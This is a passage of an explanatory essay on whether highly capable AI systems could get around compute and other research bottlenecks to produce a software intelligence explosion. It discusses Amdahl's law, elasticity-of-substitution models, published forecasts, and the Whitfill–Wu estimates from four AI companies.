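# Whether highly capable AI systems can get around apparent research bottlenecks

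## The bottleneck argument and the claim that capable systems can get around it

AI companies increasingly use their own AI systems to help develop the next ones by writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. Forecasters disagree about how much faster AI will improve as these systems take over more of this work. The disagreement is largely about what research needs besides thinking, which includes chips to test ideas on, data to train models on, time for tests to finish and, in fields such as biology, laboratories and patients. Any of these can be a *scarce input*, meaning something that researchers need and cannot quickly get more of.

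According to the *bottleneck argument*, a scarce input will keep limiting progress no matter how much intelligence is added. Critics answer that sufficiently capable systems will find *workarounds*, ways to keep research moving with less of the scarce input than seemed necessary. The disagreement matters because some forecasters expect a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software makes them better at improving it further, and progress accelerates without additional hardware. If the supply of chips for experiments sets a firm limit, this process would fade soon after it began. Otherwise, AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months or a few years.

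### Where the computing power goes

Computing power, or "compute", is the scarce input that comes up most often in this debate. AI companies use it to test research ideas, to do the final training runs for the models they release, and to run the finished models for customers and their own staff. The compute used to test ideas is called *experiment compute*, and it typically goes into training trial models of various sizes and comparing them.

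Most compute spending on AI research and development goes to work other than the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Some of the remaining compute went to generating artificial training data and to models that the companies never released, rather than to experiments. The research group Epoch AI estimates from press reports that the AI company Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on running finished models in 2025, compared with about $4.1 billion on research and development compute.

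Many of the same chips can serve all three purposes. A company short of compute for experiments can therefore divert some from serving customers, which eases the shortage without reducing how much compute its research needs. But AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a laboratory that uses them has to divide its chips between running the systems and running experiments.

### Complements and substitutes

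Economists call two inputs *complements* if more of one is of little use without the other, and *substitutes* if one can largely replace the other. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the example of an air force, which gains little from hiring more pilots if it has no planes left. Gas and electric heating are closer to substitutes, because a household with plenty of one has little need for the other.

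Most pairs of inputs fall somewhere between perfect complements and perfect substitutes, and the *elasticity of substitution* measures where. If one input becomes 10% more expensive relative to the other, users with an elasticity of 2 shift the ratio of the two by about 20%, away from the more expensive one. With an elasticity of 0.5, they shift it by only about 5%, because they cannot easily do without that input. Inputs are called complements if their elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

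In the standard economic model of production, if one input grows without limit while the other stays fixed, output rises towards a ceiling if the elasticity is below 1 and keeps rising if it is 1 or more. In AI research, the two inputs of interest are usually experiment compute and *cognitive labour*, the thinking work of people and AI systems. An elasticity below 1 would imply a *speed ceiling*, a fastest possible pace of progress on the present stock of chips, even with an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers.

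### Amdahl's law

The best-known form of the bottleneck argument comes from computer engineering. Gene Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, made a case for faster single processors over machines with many processors, on the grounds that part of the work in a program resists division among them. Later engineers turned the argument into a formula. If a share *p* of the original working time becomes *s* times faster and the rest does not change, then

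speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI makes 90 hours of a 100-hour research project 100 times faster and leaves the other 10 unchanged, the 90 hours shrink to 0.9 and the project takes 10.9 hours, which is about 9 times faster. Even if the AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 10 hours, so the speed-up could never exceed 10. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, is closely related to the economists' ceiling. When the speeds of the two parts are treated as inputs, the formula has an elasticity of substitution of one half, which makes them complements.

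Anthropic has seen the effect in its own work. Its engineers merge far more code than they used to, most of it AI-written. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's 2026 account of that work, reports that human review of the code has become a new bottleneck. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Amodei had also invoked the law publicly when talking about jobs: if AI automates most of a job, the part that people still do sets the pace.

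The critics accept the arithmetic but dispute the assumption that the remaining 10 hours stay at 10. If a workaround halves them, the project takes 5.9 hours and the speed-up rises from 9 to 17. If it cuts them to one hour, the speed-up is about 53. Speeding up the automated 90 hours further would gain almost nothing by comparison, so anyone with intelligence to spare has good reason to use it on the remaining 10.

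This reply has a precedent in computing. On a machine with 1,024 processors, Amdahl's formula allows a speed-up of only 91 if just 1% of the work can't be divided among them. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, nevertheless reported a speed-up of 1,016 for a simulation of fluid flow. He explained that the formula assumes a problem of fixed size, which is "virtually never the case". People with a bigger machine run bigger problems, and the part that they can divide grows while the rest stays much the same. The parallel with research is only partial. Gustafson's users changed the job so that the indivisible part was a smaller share of it, without making that part any shorter. A research team could do the same by picking projects that involve a great deal of thinking for each experiment, but this helps only if those projects lead to equally good results.

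### Who makes the critics' claim, and how strongly

Amodei's essay is about what a very capable AI could achieve in the five to ten years after it arrives. He imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than Nobel laureates, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and asks what would still hold them back. He lists five limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the inherent unpredictability of some systems, constraints from humans such as laws and trial requirements, and the laws of physics. Missing data limits particle physicists, for example, who have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

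Amodei argues that other factors heavily limit intelligence at first, but that over time intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors, even if they never fully dissolve". Researchers might, for instance, develop cell-culture methods that replace live animal experiments, or improve the science so that a drug needs fewer or cheaper human trials. He leaves open how fast and in what order intelligence gets around these factors, and calls this the key question. He treats physical laws as absolute. In a footnote, he expects the effect of AI building better AI to be "smaller than you might imagine", because factors other than intelligence would eventually limit what the smarter systems could do.

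Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book about the danger of superhuman AI. They answer the bottleneck argument under the heading *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They first grant Amdahl's point, using the example of a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the store and back and one spent picking out groceries. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster.

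Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that research differs from the shopping trip because thinking can replace some of the waiting. A fast enough thinker can notice that old observations already contain the answer, find a quicker test that is just as reliable, or run many quick but unreliable tests at once. It can combine several tests into one and separate the results afterwards, or build devices that do the experiments faster. It can even skip the test and design something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. They point out that engineers already adjust in this way, experimenting constantly with software because each test costs little, and planning space probes carefully because a failed launch costs a fortune. They conclude that the need for experiments is a constraint, but "a lot weaker than it may intuitively seem".

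They don't say how much "a lot" is, and their historical cases don't settle it. The first is the Human Genome Project, which its planners expected to take fifteen years and $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and most of the mapping happened in the final two years, with improved methods and equipment. The pace evidently rose a great deal near the end, but the whole project still took thirteen years, and better equipment is partly a way of getting more laboratory capacity. Their other case is Einstein's general theory of relativity, which he completed in November 1915 and which astronomers first tested on new data three and a half years later, at the solar eclipse of May 1919. (They say eight years, which is right only if counted from a prediction Einstein made in 1911, before he had the full theory.) They argue that the wait blocked no real progress, since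 the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. This example favours their argument because physicists had a precise theory and precise old measurements to check it against, whereas AI researchers mostly find out whether a training method works by trying it.

Another part of the supplement, *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, appeals to the record of AI research. Researchers struggled for decades with image recognition until the AlexNet program of 2012, with the board game Go until AlphaGo in 2016, and with fluent text until around GPT-3 in 2020. This is decent evidence that AI researchers get past obstacles, but weaker evidence that they can do so without more of a scarce input, because their inputs were growing the whole time. By the supplement's own figures, private investment in AI was over twenty times higher in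 2025 than in 2012, and there were six times as many research teams.

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought makes a narrower claim, about compute alone. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he concludes that there is a good chance a shortage of compute would not slow such an explosion until its late stages.

### Five kinds of workaround

These writers use "getting around" a limit to mean several different things. Sorting these meanings by what happens to the scarce input makes it easier to judge actual cases.

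| Kind of workaround | Example with compute as the scarce input | Effect on the scarce input |
|---|---|---|
| Wasting less of it | Finding bugs before a run starts; stopping a hopeless run early | The same research needs less |
| Using a cheaper proxy | Testing an idea on a small model and extrapolating to a large one | The research needs less, provided the proxy is reliable |
| Producing more of it | Designing better chips; building more chip factories | The research needs as much as before, and the supply grows |
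| Changing the method | Giving a finished model better tools in place of training a new one | The research needs less, or a different input |
| Obtaining it or its results from others | Renting chips; learning from a competitor which ideas worked | Somebody else provides it |

Estimates of how much waste could be removed are largely guesswork. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that the median employee of an AI company is probably 10 times worse at using compute than the best one. He extrapolates from that gap and thinks that much better choices of experiment and flawless execution could make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful. He acknowledges that the extrapolation looks quite aggressive, and nobody has observed skill at using compute beyond the human range.

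Producing more of a scarce input may matter enormously, but it does not show that research could have done without that input. Suppose that AI systems design a better chip and AI progress then speeds up. The speed-up came from more computing power, as the bottleneck argument would predict, and it had to wait for the chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) roughly estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, getting new chip technology into factories and printing a stock of chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. AI might shorten these times, but a forecaster who relies on producing more computing power is no longer claiming that software alone is enough.

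Obtaining the input from others has a similar defect. A company that rents chips uses as many as one that owns them. Copying results is more interesting, because the copier really does run fewer experiments. Denain and Wu describe how this can happen: ideas spread through publications and rumours, and competitors can train on the output of leading models or simply learn that something is possible and concentrate their efforts there. But somebody ran the original experiments, and the field as a whole saved nothing on them. Nor can a company at the front do the same, at least for results that no one has yet produced. The method therefore explains how followers keep up on few chips, and leaves open whether the leaders could have got there on as few. (Even for followers the spending data are ambiguous. Companies that copy should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs, which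 fits MiniMax and does not clearly fit Z.ai.)

The remaining workarounds that could count against the bottleneck argument are cutting waste, using proxies and changing methods. Real cases often mix different kinds of workaround. For example, when a laboratory gets better results from the same chips after reading a rival's paper, some of the gain comes from its own efficiency and some from the compute the rival used for its research.

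### The timing objection

A capable enough system may well find workarounds too late for them to matter. The software engineer Steve Newman raised this problem in April 2025 in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast published that month. In the forecast, AI research progresses 5 times faster with an AI that matches the best human engineers at coding, 25 times faster with one that matches the best researchers, 250 times faster with one far better than any researcher, and 2,000 times faster with a full superintelligence. The forecast's timeline depends heavily on these multipliers. For example, getting from an AI that matches the best researchers to one far better than any of them would take an estimated 19 years of unaided human work on software, but only about nine months at 25 times the speed.

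Newman's objection begins with Amdahl's law. Suppose that AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and that AI gives little help with 10 of them. Those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can speed up at most 100 times. The forecasters had already argued that an AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the pace even if carrying them out, which takes half of researchers' time, went no faster, because each experiment would yield more. Newman accepted that good choices can compensate to some extent, but he replied that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill, likely to come well after the skill of carrying them out. In general, he expected the judgement needed to keep progress accelerating with powerful but uneven AI to emerge only "late in the game". The early, uneven systems that most need workarounds would therefore be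 the least able to devise them. By the time a system can get around the limits on AI research, somebody may already have overcome those limits by slower means.

In response to this objection, Greenblatt pointed out that *AI 2027* defines its superhuman researcher as at least as good as the best people at any task that would otherwise hold up the work. Such systems would also run 30 times faster than humans, so they would be 30 times quicker even on Newman's 10 awkward activities. In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman withdrew the expectation that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, but added that he might now expect the milestones to take longer to reach. That seems right. If a superhuman researcher has to be good at nearly everything, people and lesser systems have to develop all those abilities without its help.

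Newman also questioned whether such speeds are possible with fairly static supplies of compute, human-produced data and human experts. One commenter asked him to imagine an AI company with only 300 research staff, all of mediocre ability and thinking 100 times more slowly than normal. The commenter argued that it would surely progress far more slowly than OpenAI on the same chips, and asked why faster and better researchers would not produce an equally large gain. But the slowdown would also occur if researchers and compute were complements. For example, an air force that loses most of its pilots flies much less, though extra pilots would not necessarily let it fly much more.

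A better reply to the timing objection is that modest workarounds do not require a superintelligence. Another participant in the original discussion observed that even blind evolution gets past its limitations by trying something else when one thing fails. The Human Genome Project's scientists, with ordinary human abilities, improved their methods while the project was running. At Anthropic, where human code review has become the new bottleneck, an AI reviewer now checks every proposed change for defects before it goes in. The company tested the tool on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the Claude website. It would have missed the rest, and people still review code, but this existing system eases a shortage of human review that AI created.

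How far this reply succeeds depends on the size of the speed-up. In the example of the 100-hour project, a workaround can raise the speed-up from 9 to 17 just by halving the 10 hours that are hard to speed up, and current systems or their users might manage that in some fields. A speed-up of 2,000 would require the entire project, including every experiment, to take three minutes, and the timing objection still applies to that.

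## Computing power for AI experiments and how hard a limit it sets

Speeding up AI research 25 or 2,000 times with a fixed stock of chips would require replacing a great many experiments with thinking. The proposal is that AI systems could make up for scarce computing power by having better ideas, designing more informative experiments and wasting fewer chips. Forecasters and economists have tried to calculate how much this could speed up research. Most use the same formula, but their answers range from about twice today's pace to no limit.

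### The formula behind the speed ceiling

Economists use the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function to relate the output of a factory or a country to the labour and machinery that go into it. In his Forethought note, Tom Davidson applies it to AI research:

*Y* = [α *K*^ρ + (1 − α) *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*Y* is the pace at which AI software improves, *K* is compute and *L* is cognitive labour. All three are multiples of their present values, so each now equals 1. The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures how much compute matters at this starting point, where 1% more compute raises the pace by about α%. The parameter ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. It is related to the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), by σ = 1/(1 − ρ). ρ is negative if the inputs are complements and positive if they are substitutes.

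Suppose that compute stays at 1 while cognitive labour, *L*, grows without limit. If ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero, and research speed approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). With equal weights (α = ½), the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ). At ρ = −0.4, for example, that is 2^2.5, or about 6 times today's pace.

The formula is undefined at ρ = 0 because it would divide by zero, but as ρ approaches zero it becomes *Y* = *K*^α *L*^(1−α), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. This function sets no upper limit on the pace, but extra labour helps less and less. With equal weights, for example, the pace rises only with the square root of cognitive labour.

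| ρ | Elasticity (σ) | Pace with 100 times the cognitive labour | Pace with 100,000 times | Speed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 6.8 | 34 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 316 | none |

(The row for ρ = −1 is the same as Amdahl's law for a project in which half the work can't go any faster.)

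The ceiling also depends heavily on the weights. Davidson defends α = ½ by pointing out that companies pay top researchers very high salaries while researchers keep asking for more compute, so more of either must be valuable. That shows only that neither weight is close to zero. Economists often estimate weights from spending, because a company that keeps its costs down will spend most on the inputs that contribute most. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. If compute therefore has a weight of two-thirds, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to less than 8, almost as low as it would be with equal weights and ρ = −0.4. The training cost includes final training runs, so compute's weight in research alone may well be lower, but nobody has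 established what it is.

### Epoch AI's objection

The best-known use of this reasoning against a software intelligence explosion is Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published in early 2025. The group had earlier estimated that an explosion would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input, but it now considered that assumption most likely wrong. Among the software fields it had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI took this as a sign that compute matters, but acknowledged that the pattern isn't enough to determine how far thinking could replace compute.

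To judge how strongly progress depends on compute, Epoch AI borrowed a number from another industry. The economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. Epoch AI concluded that a value this low would make an explosion fizzle out before software efficiency had improved even tenfold. Davidson was unsure where that figure came from, and his reconstruction converts 0.7 to a ρ of about −0.4 and so to a ceiling of 6. (The exact conversion is −0.43, which gives a ceiling of 5.)

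A ceiling on research speed doesn't by itself stop progress. The objection also depends on ideas getting harder to find, so that each improvement takes more research than the last. Once compute caps research effort, that effort can't keep up with the rising difficulty, and progress slows.

Epoch AI acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research itself, and it could not rule out that AI is an unusual field where the elasticity is 1 or more. It also noted that decades of better programming tools had not caused an explosion of scientific progress. This is consistent with research inputs being complementary, but it is weak evidence about compute in particular. On this evidence, Epoch AI considered a software-only explosion unlikely by default.

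### Davidson's replies

Davidson gives seven reasons to expect a higher ρ in AI research than in manufacturing. One is that economists find ρ hard to measure in any industry. The other six are more specific, and some are much stronger than others.

Davidson's complaint about extrapolation is hard to dispute. Studies of ρ often cover labour-to-capital ratios that vary by a factor of only about two. A software intelligence explosion would multiply cognitive labour by thousands or more while compute stayed the same, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. But this undermines every ceiling derived from the formula, including the higher ones he prefers. It is a reason to be unsure, but it doesn't particularly support the view that thinking can replace experiments.

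A commenter on the Forethought note pointed out that AI research has itself covered a much wider range. In the 13 years since AlexNet, compute for AI experiments had varied by a factor of about 100 million, and human labour at the frontier by perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. If the two were strong complements, labour should have become so scarce relative to compute that more compute was nearly useless, which evidently had not happened. Davidson found the argument compelling and took it as further evidence that ρ lies above −0.2. Another participant replied that compute had also become vastly cheaper relative to wages. Companies buy relatively more of an input as it gets cheaper unless the two inputs are perfect complements, so the change in the ratio means little unless it is compared with the change in prices.

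Davidson also argues that elasticities rise over time. The Cobb-Douglas function, with its ρ of 0, describes long-run economic growth well. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because a firm with a sudden influx of workers soon runs out of machines, but people later invent production methods that suit the new mix. Davidson thinks that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise AI research in days or weeks, where human industries took years or decades. That seems too fast. People would have to test a new way of doing research before relying on it, and if the tests are training runs, the reorganisation has to wait for chips. The long-run evidence also comes from economies that were adding machinery the whole time.

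Davidson uses a thought experiment, which he tentatively credits to Ryan Greenblatt, to argue that no ceiling can be absolute. A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions, so an unlimited number of AI researchers could work through them all by thinking and learn an experiment's result without running it. Cognitive labour would then have replaced compute completely. Davidson accepts that this is not feasible in practice. The AI researchers also run on chips, and a large language model performs billions of operations to write a single digit, so doing the sums by thought would use far more compute than the experiment it replaced. The example shows that the formula fails when cognitive labour is unlimited, but it doesn't show that the formula fails at a thousand or a million times today's cognitive labour.

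A better argument is that AI researchers would also become smarter and faster, whereas the economic estimates describe factories that take on more people. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. The respondents estimated how much faster AI would progress if all of a company's researchers were as good as its top employee rather than its median one. Their median guess was 6 times faster. If that is right, improving researchers within the human range would alone give a speed-up close to the maximum that manufacturing data imply. A real company would gain somewhat less, because it already employs its best people. Better researchers presumably choose more informative experiments, so they learn more from each chip. In the formula this acts like an increase in *K*, which a calculation that holds *K* at 1 leaves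 out.

But eight people's guesses about a hypothetical company are weak evidence, and *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) relied most prominently on similar surveys for its estimate that an AI matching the best researchers would speed up progress 25-fold with no increase in training compute. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". With equal weights, the CES formula allows a 25-fold speed-up only if the elasticity is above 0.82. The 2,000-fold speed-up they expect from a full superintelligence requires an elasticity above 0.92.

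Davidson's next reply addresses the assumption that compute stays fixed. He argues that researchers need experiments, and that they can run more of them without more chips. AI software keeps gaining *algorithmic efficiency*, meaning developers need less computing power to reach a given level of capability. When efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. Both inputs would then grow during a software intelligence explosion.

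Davidson considers the reply that progress may depend on the number of *near-frontier experiments*, test runs close in size to the largest training runs of their time. A company can't fit in more runs that each use, for example, 1% of its compute by becoming more efficient. He responds that smaller experiments may be enough, depending on how reliably their results carry over to large models. He also argues that near-frontier experiments must have become rarer over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If the number of these experiments were the limit, algorithmic progress should have slowed down, but it did not.

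It is less clear that large experiments became rarer within any one company. Another commenter on the Forethought note observed that a company that once spent $1 million on a model and now spends $100 million can still devote half of that compute to 500 runs at a thousandth of full size. Davidson answered, without much confidence, that OpenAI's biggest runs used far less than 10% of its compute in 2015 but no longer did. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 together used about 10% of its research and development compute, which left plenty for large experiments. This part of the historical argument is therefore weak, and the reply depends mostly on how useful small experiments are.

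Davidson also thinks the ceilings implied by economic estimates of ρ are implausibly low. The estimates he has heard of run from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings of roughly 2 to 100. He argues that if trillions of superintelligent researchers joined an AI company today, they could run smaller experiments, stop hopeless ones early, optimise every layer of the software and think of much better algorithms. A washing-machine factory has few comparable opportunities, which is a fair reason to distrust manufacturing data. He considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he puts ρ most likely between −0.2 and 0. This comes close to assuming the answer. His view of the ceiling comes from his own reasoning and from talking to AI researchers, and he concedes that a sceptic could simply accept a low ceiling.

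Davidson considers the last reply among the most important. In the CES formula with a negative ρ, a shortage of one input limits research progress even when the others are plentiful. Davidson suggests that there are several routes to superintelligence and only one has to work, so the objection succeeds only if compute holds back all of them. Researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, design far better experiments, build better tools around finished models, or have models produce the training data for their successors.

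The routes are not independent, though, because developers have to run a model to find out whether new tools or data have improved it, and generating training data with AI systems also takes compute. A company could still move from one route to the next as each runs out. The reply is therefore quite strong for a modest speed-up but weaker for an explosion, which would have to continue through many successive improvements.

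Davidson's own forecast is cautious, giving a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion. He defines this as an increase of at least 100,000 times in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. Effective training compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so nearly all of the gain would have to come from software. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency has been tripling each year. At that rate, a 100,000-fold gain takes about ten and a half years, so Davidson's explosion would require progress to average more than ten times that pace while ideas were getting harder to find.

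That is still below even odds, and Davidson says he can't tell whether he disagrees with Epoch AI on the bottom line. He is more confident that compute would not matter much early on, because he argues that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until cognitive labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But with equal weights and 1,000 times the cognitive labour, the results already differ about threefold, with a pace 10 times today's at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times at ρ = 0.

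### An estimate from four AI companies

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first attempt to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, begin by working out what an explosion would require. They assume that algorithms improve according to

rate of improvement = θ *A*^φ *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *F* is the CES function of research compute and cognitive labour, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for people duplicating each other's work. The exponent φ describes whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. They then suppose that AI systems can fully replace human researchers, so that better algorithms let the same chips run more of them and *L* rises with *A*.

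The condition for explosive progress now depends on the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 1, φ + λ must exceed 1, which earlier research suggests is possible. If it is exactly 1, φ + (1 − α)λ must exceed 1. If it is below 1, φ alone must exceed 1. With φ above 1, even a fixed group of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

These conditions can be checked against rough estimates. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the "returns to research effort", *r*, which equals λ/(1 − φ) in this notation. If *r* is above 1, growth in research effort more than offsets the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9, so an explosion looks feasible if the elasticity is above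 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case), there is no speed ceiling, but an explosion requires *r* multiplied by the weight of cognitive labour to exceed 1. With equal weights, that product is only 0.6 to 0.95, so these estimates imply no explosion in that case.

Davidson's point that experiments will need less compute would change the result if better algorithms multiplied a company's experiments as fast as its AI researchers. The two inputs would then grow together, so neither would hold the other back, and an *r* above 1 would be enough for progress to accelerate, whatever the elasticity. But if only near-frontier experiments count, better algorithms wouldn't increase their number, because they improve the experiments and the frontier runs in the same proportion. Much of the dispute about elasticity is therefore about which experiments researchers need.

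Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity under both assumptions. They used 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They inferred the elasticity from how companies changed their mix of staff and compute as relative prices changed. This method assumes that every company picks the cheapest combination of staff and compute each year, which may not hold when chips or good researchers are hard to get.

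Using raw compute as the measure, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make them strong substitutes. Using the number of near-frontier experiments instead, the estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make labour and near-frontier experiments perfect complements. In that case, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more of these experiments.

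The gap arises because compute became either cheaper or more expensive relative to wages, depending on what the companies were buying. If they were buying raw computation, a given amount became much cheaper while they spent a growing share of their money on it, which means they were using it to replace something else. A near-frontier experiment became more expensive, because frontier models grew faster than the price of computation fell. If companies were buying those experiments, their growing share of spending suggests that they couldn't do without them.

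Whitfill and Wu see arguments for both versions. The data are better for plain compute. But if that version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the estimate, yet the estimate changed drastically.

They also repeated the analysis using only DeepMind, for which they had the best wage data, and got 2.30 for plain compute and about zero for near-frontier experiments. Using only the years from 2020 on, they got 1.49 and −0.77. They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but when they calculated compute prices a different way, the estimate for plain compute fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the complements side of 1. The lower estimate is not reliably different from 1, and with equal weights it would still allow a speed ceiling of over 300. Even so, an estimate this sensitive to the choice of price series should not be relied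 on heavily.

### How companies divide their research compute

The figure for research compute is the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Because they had no better data, they applied that ratio to all four companies in every year, and they warn that this could make the near-frontier estimate in particular badly wrong.

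The assumption largely determines what the calculation can show. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Once the calculation also adjusts for training compute, only the number of employees can vary with prices. An estimate near zero then means companies did not hire fewer people as staff became relatively expensive. It is very weak evidence about whether those people could have managed with fewer experiments. The estimate of 2.58 has a related problem, since "research compute" in the data is training compute divided by three. Companies may have scaled up training because larger models worked better, rather than because compute was a cheap replacement for staff.

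Later work on spending makes Whitfill and Wu's assumed ratio of research to training, one to three, look doubtful even for OpenAI in 2024. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how the company had divided its compute, using reports based on documents for investors. These gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research figure spread costs over "multiple years", so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled it. It then combined the two into a $5 billion total, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes training from research. If everything except the final training runs were research, the ratio would be about nine to one.

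An error of that size could do harm because the ratio varies. If the error were the same for every company and year, it would shift all the observations equally and be harmless. By the same calculation, Denain and Wu's estimated shares imply a ratio of about seven to one at Z.ai and three to one at MiniMax, though MiniMax looks more like the others if its video models are left out. Hardly any figures exist for earlier years.

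These estimates also imply that at most 77% to 90% of research and development compute at the three companies goes to experiments. The true share is lower by an unknown amount, because not everything outside the final runs was an experiment. The figures also measure spending, not computation. Chips stand idle more often during experiments than during final runs, as teams wait, fix bugs and restart failed jobs, so experiments account for a smaller share of computation than of spending. Better-organised researchers, human or AI, could presumably reduce that idle time.

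So far, companies have mostly dealt with the shortage by getting more chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Some compute is also moving to AI systems that do research work. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently thinks this is a good use of scarce chips. Without knowing the starting share, however, outsiders can't tell how much experiment compute it gave up, or whether the same research now needs fewer experiments.

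### Experiments on the experimenters

Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* likewise calls the evidence on compute mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the replacement of human researchers by AI. It leaves experiment compute for future research, but acknowledges that compute could be a strong complement to researchers' work.

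Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate needs experiments more than further modelling. The most direct experiment would randomly assign compute budgets to research teams and measure how much each team improves an algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising the amount of labour too. They admit that this would be expensive and propose using AI systems as the labour, which would cost less. An even cheaper option is for companies to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

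The survey would be easy to run, but doubling an input is too small a change to settle the question. With equal weights, doubling cognitive labour raises the pace by 41% in the Cobb-Douglas case and by 38% at ρ = −0.4, and no manager could tell those apart. Large changes are far more revealing, since a team with a hundredth of its usual compute would work at 10% of its normal pace in the Cobb-Douglas case and at only 4% at ρ = −0.4. Cutting compute is also much cheaper than adding it, so a company could try this with AI researchers on a small project. However, the result would apply to today's AI researchers, and smarter ones might cope better with less compute.

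Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much past software progress came from better data. If most of it did, cleverer algorithms may matter less than forecasters assume, and an explosion driven by software alone would be less likely. They also propose testing the same algorithms in training runs of many sizes to see whether the best ones in small runs remain the best in large ones. Checking this at the frontier would take a frontier-sized training run, and only a handful of companies could afford one for this purpose.

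## Small experiments in place of large ones

Much of the dispute about compute depends on how large experiments have to be. If a company can test an idea with a thousandth of the compute of its largest training run, it can test a thousand ideas with the compute of one large run. But small runs are only a proxy for large ones, and a company that relies on them and picks the wrong method may waste far more compute than it saved.

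### How a small run predicts a large one

Developers track a language model's training by its *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls in a regular way as training compute grows, and researchers describe the pattern with a *scaling law*, commonly of the form

loss = *E* + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

*C* is training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate the constants *a* and *b* from trial runs.

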